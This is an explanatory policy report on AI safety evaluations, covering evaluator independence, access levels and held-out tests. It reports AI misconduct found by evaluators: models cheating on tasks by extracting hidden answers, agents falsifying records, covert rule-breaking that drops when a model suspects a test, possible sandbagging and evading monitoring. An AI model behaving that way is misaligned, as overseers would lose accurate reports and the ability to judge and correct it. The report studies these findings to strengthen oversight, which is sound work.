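METR's funding policy makes an exception for free use of companies' models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in this investigation. Credits spent on reading transcripts don't pay anyone's salary, so they are a poor way to buy a favourable report. But an evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company's help to do its work.

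The complaints also imply opposite biases. Someone close to OpenAI would be tempted to go easy on it, while someone who fears advanced AI would be tempted to exaggerate the incident. METR's footnote gives some support to the first worry, but there is less sign of the second. METR reported only rare and weak evidence that agents had tried to hide from humans, and warned that its AI analysts might have overstated how impressive the agents' coordination was.

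AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Some overlap is unavoidable, as they say, because many of the people who know how to test these systems learned by building them, but some ties can still do harm. Disclosing them takes almost no effort. Cooling-off periods are more disruptive because they keep scarce experts from working, although a rule could bar a former Anthropic employee from evaluating Anthropic's models for a year and still let that person test OpenAI's.

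Evaluators outside this circle have their own interests. Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, is a defence contractor, so a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon might not regard it as neutral. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Rivals would look hard for flaws, but each would gain from a competitor's failure, as Amazon stood to gain in June.

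## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

People who object to METR's ties, or to the auditors that companies will hire under the White House Accord, mostly fear that a compromised evaluator will soften its report. Evidence from other industries suggests they are right to worry. But even an evaluator that reports every result truthfully can mislead an authority if someone with a stake in the result chose the test.

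### How an honest report can mislead

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains this with a prosecutor and a judge. The law requires the prosecutor to report everything the investigation finds, but he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict only the guilty 30% if the investigation were perfect.

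The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then look guilty. The judge sees a 50% chance of guilt in each of these cases and convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how he designed the investigation and he has told her nothing false.

Now suppose that 20% of new AI models are dangerous and that an authority approves a model only if the risk is 5% or less. Without a test, it would refuse them all. The developer designs a test that passes every safe model and a fraction *q* of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous models among those that pass is then:

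0.2*q* / (0.8 + 0.2*q*)

This equals 5% when *q* is 4/19, or about 21%. Of 1,000 models, 800 safe ones and about 42 dangerous ones pass, and the authority approves all 842.

The authority gets no benefit from the developer's test, even though the test leads to only about 42 more approvals than the 800 a perfect test would have produced. In the terms of the first section, a 5% limit means that the authority counts releasing a dangerous model as 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one. With no test, it holds back 800 safe models, a loss of 800. With the developer's test, it releases about 42 dangerous models, each counted as a loss of 19, so the total is also 800. A perfect test would have reduced the loss to zero.

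The authority can counter this by announcing that it will ignore any test that passes more than, say, 5% of dangerous models. The announcement is credible because the authority loses nothing by refusing models that pass the developer's preferred test. A test that just met the 5% standard would leave 10 dangerous models among 810 passes, a risk of 1.2%. The developer also has to choose a stricter test if the authority is more suspicious at the outset. If the authority starts out believing that 40% of models are dangerous, it will stop approving models once the developer's test passes more than about 8% of the dangerous ones.

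An authority can use the same trick when it has to persuade someone else. For example, an authority that wants to block models might have to convince a judge that each one is more likely than not to be dangerous, with ties going to the authority. It could choose a test that fails all 200 dangerous models and 200 of the 800 safe ones. The judge would then uphold 400 bans, half of them on safe models.

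Developers don't know their tests' false-pass rates precisely enough to tune one to exactly 21%, but they do know whether many of their choices will raise or lower the rate. For example, a smaller token budget or fewer attempts will usually let more dangerous models through. The example also understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that the authority knows the false-pass rate. If the authority believes the rate is 21% and it is really 50%, 100 of the 900 models that pass are dangerous. That is a risk of 11%, more than twice what the authority meant to accept.

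### Reporting the best of several tests

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor can't hide a result once he has it. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same without this assumption if the interested party publicly chooses what to find out and then decides how much of it to reveal. Roughly speaking, this is because the other side treats silence as bad news. Hiding results becomes a problem when outsiders don't know how many tests the developer ran.

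Suppose a test passes every safe model and wrongly passes a dangerous one 20% of the time. If 20% of models are dangerous, a model that passes has a 4.8% chance of being dangerous, just inside the authority's limit. Now the developer runs three independent tests of this quality and publishes only the best result. The chance that a dangerous model passes at least one is:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

So the false-pass rate is about 49%, and the real risk of a model with a published pass is 10.9%. An authority that thinks it has seen the only test will still calculate the risk as 4.8%.

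If the developer had to publish all three results and the authority required three passes, a dangerous model would get through only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The risk after approval would be about 0.2%. The same three tests can therefore more than double the risk or nearly remove it, depending on whether the authority sees all the results. Real tests often share blind spots, such as the same weak prompts, which reduces both effects.

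Selective reporting can happen in good faith. A team that gets an alarming result may suspect a bug, look for one, fix it and run the test again. A reassuring result is less likely to get the same scrutiny. Selection can also happen when outside evaluators run the tests, because the developer can ask three of them how they would approach the job and hire the one whose method seems least likely to find anything. All three may be honest, but after a few rounds they will know which methods win contracts.

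### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when these arrangements change comes from Indian factories. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study described here chose and paid private firms to do their audits. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

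Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system with the state regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
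- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Towards the end, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. In the back-checks, 19% were in that band and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that by about 80%.

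Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported much more truthfully where the new rules applied. This is probably the most useful finding for AI, where much of the argument is about which evaluators are trustworthy, because it shows that the terms of the job affected how truthfully the same firm reported.

The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator penalised plants. It used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so better reports changed behaviour mostly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

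The experiment can't show which part of the package was responsible for its effects. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised when the bonuses started. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still hire auditors with a reputation for leniency, and a higher fee alone would still allow side payments.

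False reporting also continued under the new system, though at a lower level. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The trial was also short, at two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Bond ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and they used to charge the investors who read the grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between those dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

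While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the economy or bond market can't easily explain the rise, because it would have affected Moody's ratings too.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A neutral change in method would probably not have favoured just those bonds.

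Bonsall (2014) raises a serious objection in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, arguing that the ratings became more generous because the agencies knew more. An issuer under contract with an agency may share private information with it. Bonsall found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change to issuer-pay.

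Both accounts could be partly right, since an agency can learn more about all its clients and still be too lenient with the most lucrative ones. Bonsall's argument matters for AI because outside evaluators also depend on what the developer chooses to show them, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation. If a reform made evaluators more independent but developers less willing to share information, a licensing authority could end up knowing less.

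Ownership ties can matter as well as fees. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied two shareholders that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to bonds from important companies that those shareholders had also invested in. A ban on payments from developers would not address a similar tie, such as an investor owning stakes in both a developer and the firm that tests its models.

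Making someone else pay can just change the direction of the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that people asked to produce ratings leaned towards the position of their investor clients, although scrutiny from the rated company's investors reduced the effect. By the same logic, an evaluator that depends on a licensing authority for work has a reason to find what the authority expects, which may be that a system is dangerous.

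Readers can correct for some of this if they have a second opinion. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded higher interest when an issuer-paid rating was more favourable than an investor-paid rating of the same company. An authority can similarly discount results from a developer's preferred evaluator, but only if a comparable evaluator has tested the same model.

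### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators who want repeat business have the same incentive to please their clients as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. But the size of the effect in Gujarat is a much weaker guide to AI evaluation, which differs from pollution auditing in several ways that make the problem harder to fix.

The most important difference is that AI evaluations have no agreed correct result to check against. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same kind of equipment, and the law set the limit. Repeating an AI test can expose an invented score or a configuration error, but it can't show that the test was too easy. AISI and Irregular, for example, reached different results on GPT-6 Astra, though neither misreported anything. If an authority paid evaluators for matching a back-check, it would partly be paying them to share the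 back-checker's assumptions.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that may be a partial substitute. The person in charge secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector reports it. An authority could give evaluators a model with a deliberately planted, hidden dangerous behaviour and count how many found it. A planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in training, so this would be only a rough measure of an evaluator's skill, but repeated misses would be a reason to question the evaluator's work.

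AI safety evaluation also involves far fewer organisations than the Gujarat experiment, which had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of plants. Only a few organisations can run the hardest cyber or biology tests, and once an authority has excluded those with conflicts of interest, it might have only one or two left to enter in a lottery. There are few leading developers, so an evaluator that upsets one can lose a large share of its possible income.

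Lenient evaluators are hard to catch when they test few models. Suppose an evaluator misses half of all dangerous models, and tests ten major models in a year, two of them dangerous. It has a one in four chance of catching both and finishing the year with a perfect record. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers could compare more than a thousand pairs of readings.

One advantage of a small market is that a well-known evaluator has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better reasons to protect their reputations, but think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

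Finally, AI tests change quickly. The Gujarat auditors measured the same pollutants every season, so a regulator could specify the work and price it. AI evaluators have to invent harder tasks as models improve, and much of their skill is in trying approaches that the contract doesn't specify.

### The evidence from AI itself

There is very little direct evidence that who chooses or pays an evaluator affects the results of AI safety evaluations. No published study seems to have given the same model to evaluators the developer chose and evaluators it didn't choose, then compared their findings. The closest evidence is probably METR's admission that its relationships with AI companies influenced its drafting, which comes from a case where the developer paid no fee.

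Other kinds of AI audit don't settle the question either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears too narrow in scope to have changed employers' behaviour much, but this doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight, which is also a different matter from measuring bias.

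A developer or an authority could run the missing experiment by giving one model to two evaluators, one picked by the developer and one drawn by lot, with the same access, time and computing budget. New releases are too rare to give a firm answer quickly, but older models could provide more cases. The experiment would be worth running soon. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and arrangements that become law before anyone has tested them will be hard to change.

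Until someone does this, the case for changing who chooses and pays the evaluator rests on the logic of persuasion and on evidence from other industries. That is enough to expect some bias in the developer's favour when the developer does both, but not to estimate how much.

### A clearinghouse for AI evaluations

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat reforms. This memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee their work. Fees from developers that opted in would fund the system, which would also support new auditing firms. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit, so developers wouldn't choose their own.

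Accreditation is the least novel part, since Deborah Raji had already suggested an oversight board to certify auditors and set standards, along with a national incident reporting system, in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) recommends accreditation and independence rules based on the European Union's "notified bodies", which check products such as medical devices before sale. Certification keeps out unqualified auditors, but it does little to reduce a qualified auditor's incentive to please a client in order to be hired again. Manufacturers generally choose and pay their notified body, and every auditor in the Gujarat study held a certificate from the regulator.

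Assignment and pooled fees are therefore the parts most likely to make a difference. They also separate who pays for evaluations from who conducts them, which people often confuse. Thurnherr and colleagues discuss the argument that AI companies should bear most of the cost of evaluations because they stand to gain the most from advanced models, but warn against concluding that the companies should also do the evaluating. With a pool, developers can fund the system without paying a particular evaluator.

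The clearinghouse would also have to control the scope of each audit. If the developer still decided which dangers to cover, which version of the model to supply and how many attempts to allow, it could choose a test like the one that passes 21% of dangerous models. Even an honest evaluator assigned by the clearinghouse could then pass a dangerous model. The memo's main mechanism, matching auditors to audits, doesn't solve this problem.

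Honest work would also cost more. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had reported paying. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant in total and, very tentatively, that its benefits were $7,300. An AI evaluation costs far more than measuring smoke, as METR's $400,000 of model access showed.

A flat fee could even do harm, because an evaluator that keeps whatever it doesn't spend can save money by trying less hard to draw out what a model can do. That makes the model look safer. The pool should probably pay for computing separately, at cost, and set a minimum level of effort.

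A new evaluator also needs time to learn the developer's systems and agree on how to protect its secrets, which is awkward when a release is weeks away. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields, one auditor should stay for more than a year before another takes over. That would suit AI developers, who release several models a year, but it would also give the evaluator more time to grow close to the people it is judging.

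The voluntary fee is a bigger weakness. Audits were compulsory for eligible plants in Gujarat, and the regulator could close a plant that didn't submit one. Roughly 30% of the plants in the study still submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were among them. An opt-in clearinghouse would let the developer with the most to hide stay out without breaking any rule. It would also let large members threaten to withdraw their funding. If six companies contributed equally, one that disliked its results could cut the budget by a sixth by leaving. A compulsory fee would remove that threat, but it would need a law and meet much more resistance.

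Government, as well as industry, could capture evaluators. The memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It cites *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, on the president's power to remove agency commissioners. The Federation of American Scientists takes this as a reason to have private auditors do the testing under government oversight. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and it would decide who could audit. An administration that disliked an evaluator could refuse to accredit it, without having to interfere with any results. This worry is plausible, given the White House's changes to CAISI this year and some officials' complaints about METR.

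Choosing auditors at random would limit this power, but only if the list of eligible auditors were fair. Congress could require the clearinghouse to publish its criteria and its reasons for each refusal, and let rejected evaluators appeal to a court. Political fights over the list would continue, but they would be easier to follow than a private negotiation between a developer and the auditor it wants to hire.

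## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

Even an evaluator that a clearinghouse picked at random and paid a flat fee would see only what the developer let it see. How much access it needs depends on what it has to show. To show that a model is dangerous, an evaluator may only have to set it a task and watch it succeed, as AISI did with Zero Energy. Showing that a model is safe is harder, because a harmless result has several possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, the tester may have prompted it badly, a safeguard may have blocked a harmful response, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Deeper access mostly helps the evaluator rule out the last three.

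### What each kind of access makes testable

The least a developer can offer before release is black-box access, which means sending the model requests and reading its answers. This is enough to test whether known jailbreaks work or whether the model helps with a particular harmful task. It can't rule out worse behavior, because nobody can try every request. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. An evaluator who sends 3,000 of them has a 74% chance of never seeing it (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰), and would need to send about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers who have to wait for the public release are worse off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on how fast customers can send requests may leave them with too few answers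 for a reliable result.

Reading a model's reasoning text helps an evaluator explain a low score. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not sandbagging, and also caught it cheating many times. The reasoning is useful only if the model writes down what it is actually doing.

An evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, such as the one AISI used for Zero Energy, to avoid mistaking a refusal for inability. An evaluator who also has to judge the safeguards needs the public version too.

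Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. It can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. In the example above, an evaluator could use them to calculate the chance of one particular dangerous reply without sending thousands of requests, although the same dangerous content can be worded in many ways. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. This tests whether a little training would bring out a skill that the model doesn't normally show, which matters most if customers will be able to retrain it.

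White-box access gives evaluators the rest, including the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a request. Evaluators can search these for signs of things that don't appear in the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues think some problems, such as a hidden backdoor that makes a model misbehave when it sees a trigger, are very hard to find from answers alone, even for someone who has all the training data.

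Other claims concern how the developer made the model. In November 2025 METR concluded that OpenAI had made no changes to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's architecture or training incentives that mattered for the risks under study. METR could not have learned this by questioning the model. Training information can also help show whether a company has removed a bad behaviour or only taught the model to hide it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes this among the questions assessors should examine.

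Checking claims about the company itself requires access to its staff and internal systems. For example, a developer may say that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that misbehaved inside the company. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring, and in October 2026 METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research. Both found new vulnerabilities. Investigating an incident requires even more access. According to The Decoder, the access METR wants includes running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, which could take weeks or months.

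Time and computing power limit what evaluators can do with their access. An evaluator with one week can't make much use of many internal documents. Log-probabilities can save some time because they give precise estimates from fewer runs, but they don't help an evaluator who has to build a new test.

### Access Levels and the EU's standard

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify what access each of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to fill this gap. These describe what an evaluator receives, whereas Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how much confidence the evaluator's conclusions deserve.

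- **AL1 (best practice):** The evaluator gets black-box access, including the reasoning text, checkpoints from training and versions with safeguards off. It also gets basic facts about the training data, a description of the safeguards, and the developer's word on its own test results. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2 (state of the art):** The developer adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the responses of its safety classifiers and a detailed account of how it ran its own tests. This might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
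- **AL3 (more innovative):** The developer adds full access to activations and classifiers, a breakdown of the training data, and complete internal reports and transcripts. This might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

The first two levels require at least 20 business days, which the Code describes as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods, and AL3 requires more.

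Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could offer AL2 now. By their reasoning, a licensing authority may need white-box access, because under licensing, formal or de facto, release always depends on the evaluation. As of January 2026, however, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The match between the levels and the Code is the researchers' interpretation, and the AI Office could adopt another. A list of levels also can't fix a weakness in the Code's wording, which defines best practice partly by what model providers already accept. If every developer refuses deeper access, it doesn't become best practice.

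### What evaluators have had in practice

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, METR said it had evaluated them in a relatively short time and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected more effort to draw out better performance. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* also quotes METR's view that testing capabilities before release is not enough to manage the risk on its own. METR said the work took three weeks and OpenAI's system card says 15 days, which makes it one of the longer evaluations on record.

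The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures, with Claude Opus 4.6 doing the research and miclchen spot-checking it. Here are some of them:

| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
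| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biosecurity tests) | 8 days |

All of these access periods are shorter than 20 business days, so they fall short of AL1, the lowest proposed level, on time alone. GPT-5 came closest, since METR first got access four weeks before release. Many companies don't publish these figures, so the list may not be typical. But three working days of access to a leading model, seven months after the Code appeared, is hard to defend as appropriate.

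Apollo Research also received Opus 4.6 before launch, but gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Declining was probably more useful to readers than a rushed assessment would have been.

The depth of access has improved more than the time evaluators get. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning text and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

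The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't trust any of these numbers. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research. Access to the model's weights would probably not have helped much, because METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on and time to build them.

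METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But it warned that a future model that showed less bad behaviour might only have learned to evade monitoring. METR argued that evaluators can't distinguish this from a real improvement with an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

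The widest access so far came in a pilot run by METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact their own information. They could also leave the pilot silently at any point, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

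### Apollo's case for looking inside the model

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that a model's answers alone are no longer enough to judge the risk of losing control of an AI system. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a post it wrote with the auditing institute AVERI, explains that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. A deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends, so its answers would look the same as a safe model's.

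Access to a model's reasoning text helps an evaluator if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's reasoning to see whether such thoughts changed its behaviour. When the researchers removed the passages about being tested, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, so only the change within each pair means much, but in both experiments o3 covertly broke rules less often when its reasoning mentioned being tested. An outsider with ordinary black-box access could not have run either experiment, because both required editing the model's reasoning partway through.

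Test awareness is harder to detect when a model doesn't write it down. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned the possibility of a test only 0.8% of the time. An evaluator who relied on the reasoning text would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to the model's reasoning text, its activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer has a tool that makes a model less likely to treat a situation as a test, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. It also proposes a general rule that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

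This evidence casts doubt on black-box results on deception, but it is less conclusive about the remedy. Methods for reading activations also make mistakes. Apollo gives no error rate, and if a detector wrongly fired 5% of the time, most of that 6.5% would be false alarms. Anthropic also did this work with its own well-equipped team, so it doesn't show what a visiting evaluator would find in two weeks. Apollo would gain from rules that gave evaluators more work, but its rule about equal access is reasonable, because a company that already has the tools can't easily argue that they are useless or impossible to build.

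### What developers risk

A developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or involvement. Weights have leaked through research access before, in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

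Smaller secrets can leak as well. Researchers have recovered part of a commercial model from its public interface's outputs. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

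Deeper access also takes up staff time. METR sent more than two dozen questions to review one section of one Anthropic risk report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Somebody who knew the answers had to stop other work to write them. Twenty business days is also a long time to hold a finished model while competitors release theirs. If the developer hands over an unfinished model to save time, the model may change so much before launch that the evaluator's results no longer apply to it.

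Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. An evaluator can study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work at the developer's offices. Temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a single contact person help with the rest. These precautions are common in other industries, but they don't shorten the four weeks.

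### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The fullest attempt to match precautions to risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the work. Its Access–Risk Matrix has a row for each type of access, such as querying the model or reading its internals, and a column for each type of harm, such as model theft or accidental exposure. Most cells hold a rating. High means the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. Medium means the access helps significantly, and low means it contributes only a little.

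An evaluator who wants to repeat Anthropic's search for unspoken test awareness needs to read the model's internals. In the table, this access has a high risk rating for model theft because someone could copy the weights or steal the design. According to a second table of precautions, the developer should keep the weights in a secure environment that doesn't allow exports. The two sides should screen the people involved, limit access to what the evaluation needs, and log and review each session. The contract should protect intellectual property and require the evaluator to destroy the data afterwards.

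But the row covers both activations and weights, and this evaluator needs only activations. The developer could run the evaluator's detector on its own servers and send back one score per transcript. Scores for 10,000 transcripts would fill less than 100 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a strict limit on outgoing data would prevent theft of the weights without interfering with the test. The rating for this narrower task should therefore be well below high, and Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and dependent on context. If the evaluator needed the raw activations, some risk would remain, because enough of them can help an attacker reconstruct parts of a model.

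The drawback of this arrangement is that the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the detector on the right model and returned the real scores. Secure hardware might eventually reduce that need for trust.

A developer could misuse the matrix by treating every high rating as a reason to refuse access. Simple querying has a high rating for jailbreaks, since people find jailbreaks by sending requests, but nobody proposes to stop outsiders from querying models. The ratings describe how much a type of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is or what the public loses if the evaluation doesn't happen. The study also leaves out access by government regulators, so a licensing authority would have to adapt the matrix.

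### Whether deeper access changes the verdict

Developers and evaluators could settle much of the question of how much access is needed by collecting cases in which deeper access changed a conclusion, and a few already exist. Editing o3's reasoning nearly doubled its measured rate of covert rule-breaking. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR did not learn that agents had falsified records until OpenAI gave it many more transcripts. The exercises inside Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in monitoring systems that an outsider with only a model and a list of prompts could not have attacked.

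METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more mixed evidence for the value of extra access. For a review published in March, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Using non-public material, METR found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of automated research had since provided the missing support.

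Nobody seems to have published a case in which an outside evaluator passed a closed model based on its answers, then changed its conclusion after examining the model's internals. A developer could cheaply test whether this happens by opening access in stages. The evaluator would record its conclusion at AL1 and lodge it with a third party, do the same at AL2, then finish at AL3.

A single verdict reversed by deeper access would be strong evidence for allowing it, but a run of unchanged verdicts would be much weaker evidence against it. The first section's invented figures set the loss from wrongly holding back a safe model at 1, and the loss from releasing a dangerous one at 99 for the authority and 9 for the developer. If deeper access causes a delay with a loss of 0.1, the authority should want it whenever it catches an otherwise missed dangerous model in more than about one in 1,000 evaluations,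 and the developer only if it does so in more than about one in 90. Twelve evaluations without a reversal would still be consistent with a rate as high as one in five, so they couldn't show whether either side should want deeper access. Researchers could collect many more cases from open-weight models with planted dangerous behaviours, where they already have full access and know the right answer.

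## Can a test be kept secret and still be trusted?

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator can tell little from a test if the model has already learned the answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data, even accidentally. The usual precaution is a held-out test, whose questions the testers keep from the developer. But a developer whose release depends on the test then can't check whether the answer key is right, whether the questions are fair to its model, or whether they have much to do with the danger they are supposed to measure.

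### Who could see FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over access to test questions concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI said its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, and the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the test.

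Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms on which OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except that it would get only the questions for a held-out set of 50, which Epoch was still finishing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly. Epoch could tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that the sponsor was an AI company, but many didn't know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the material.

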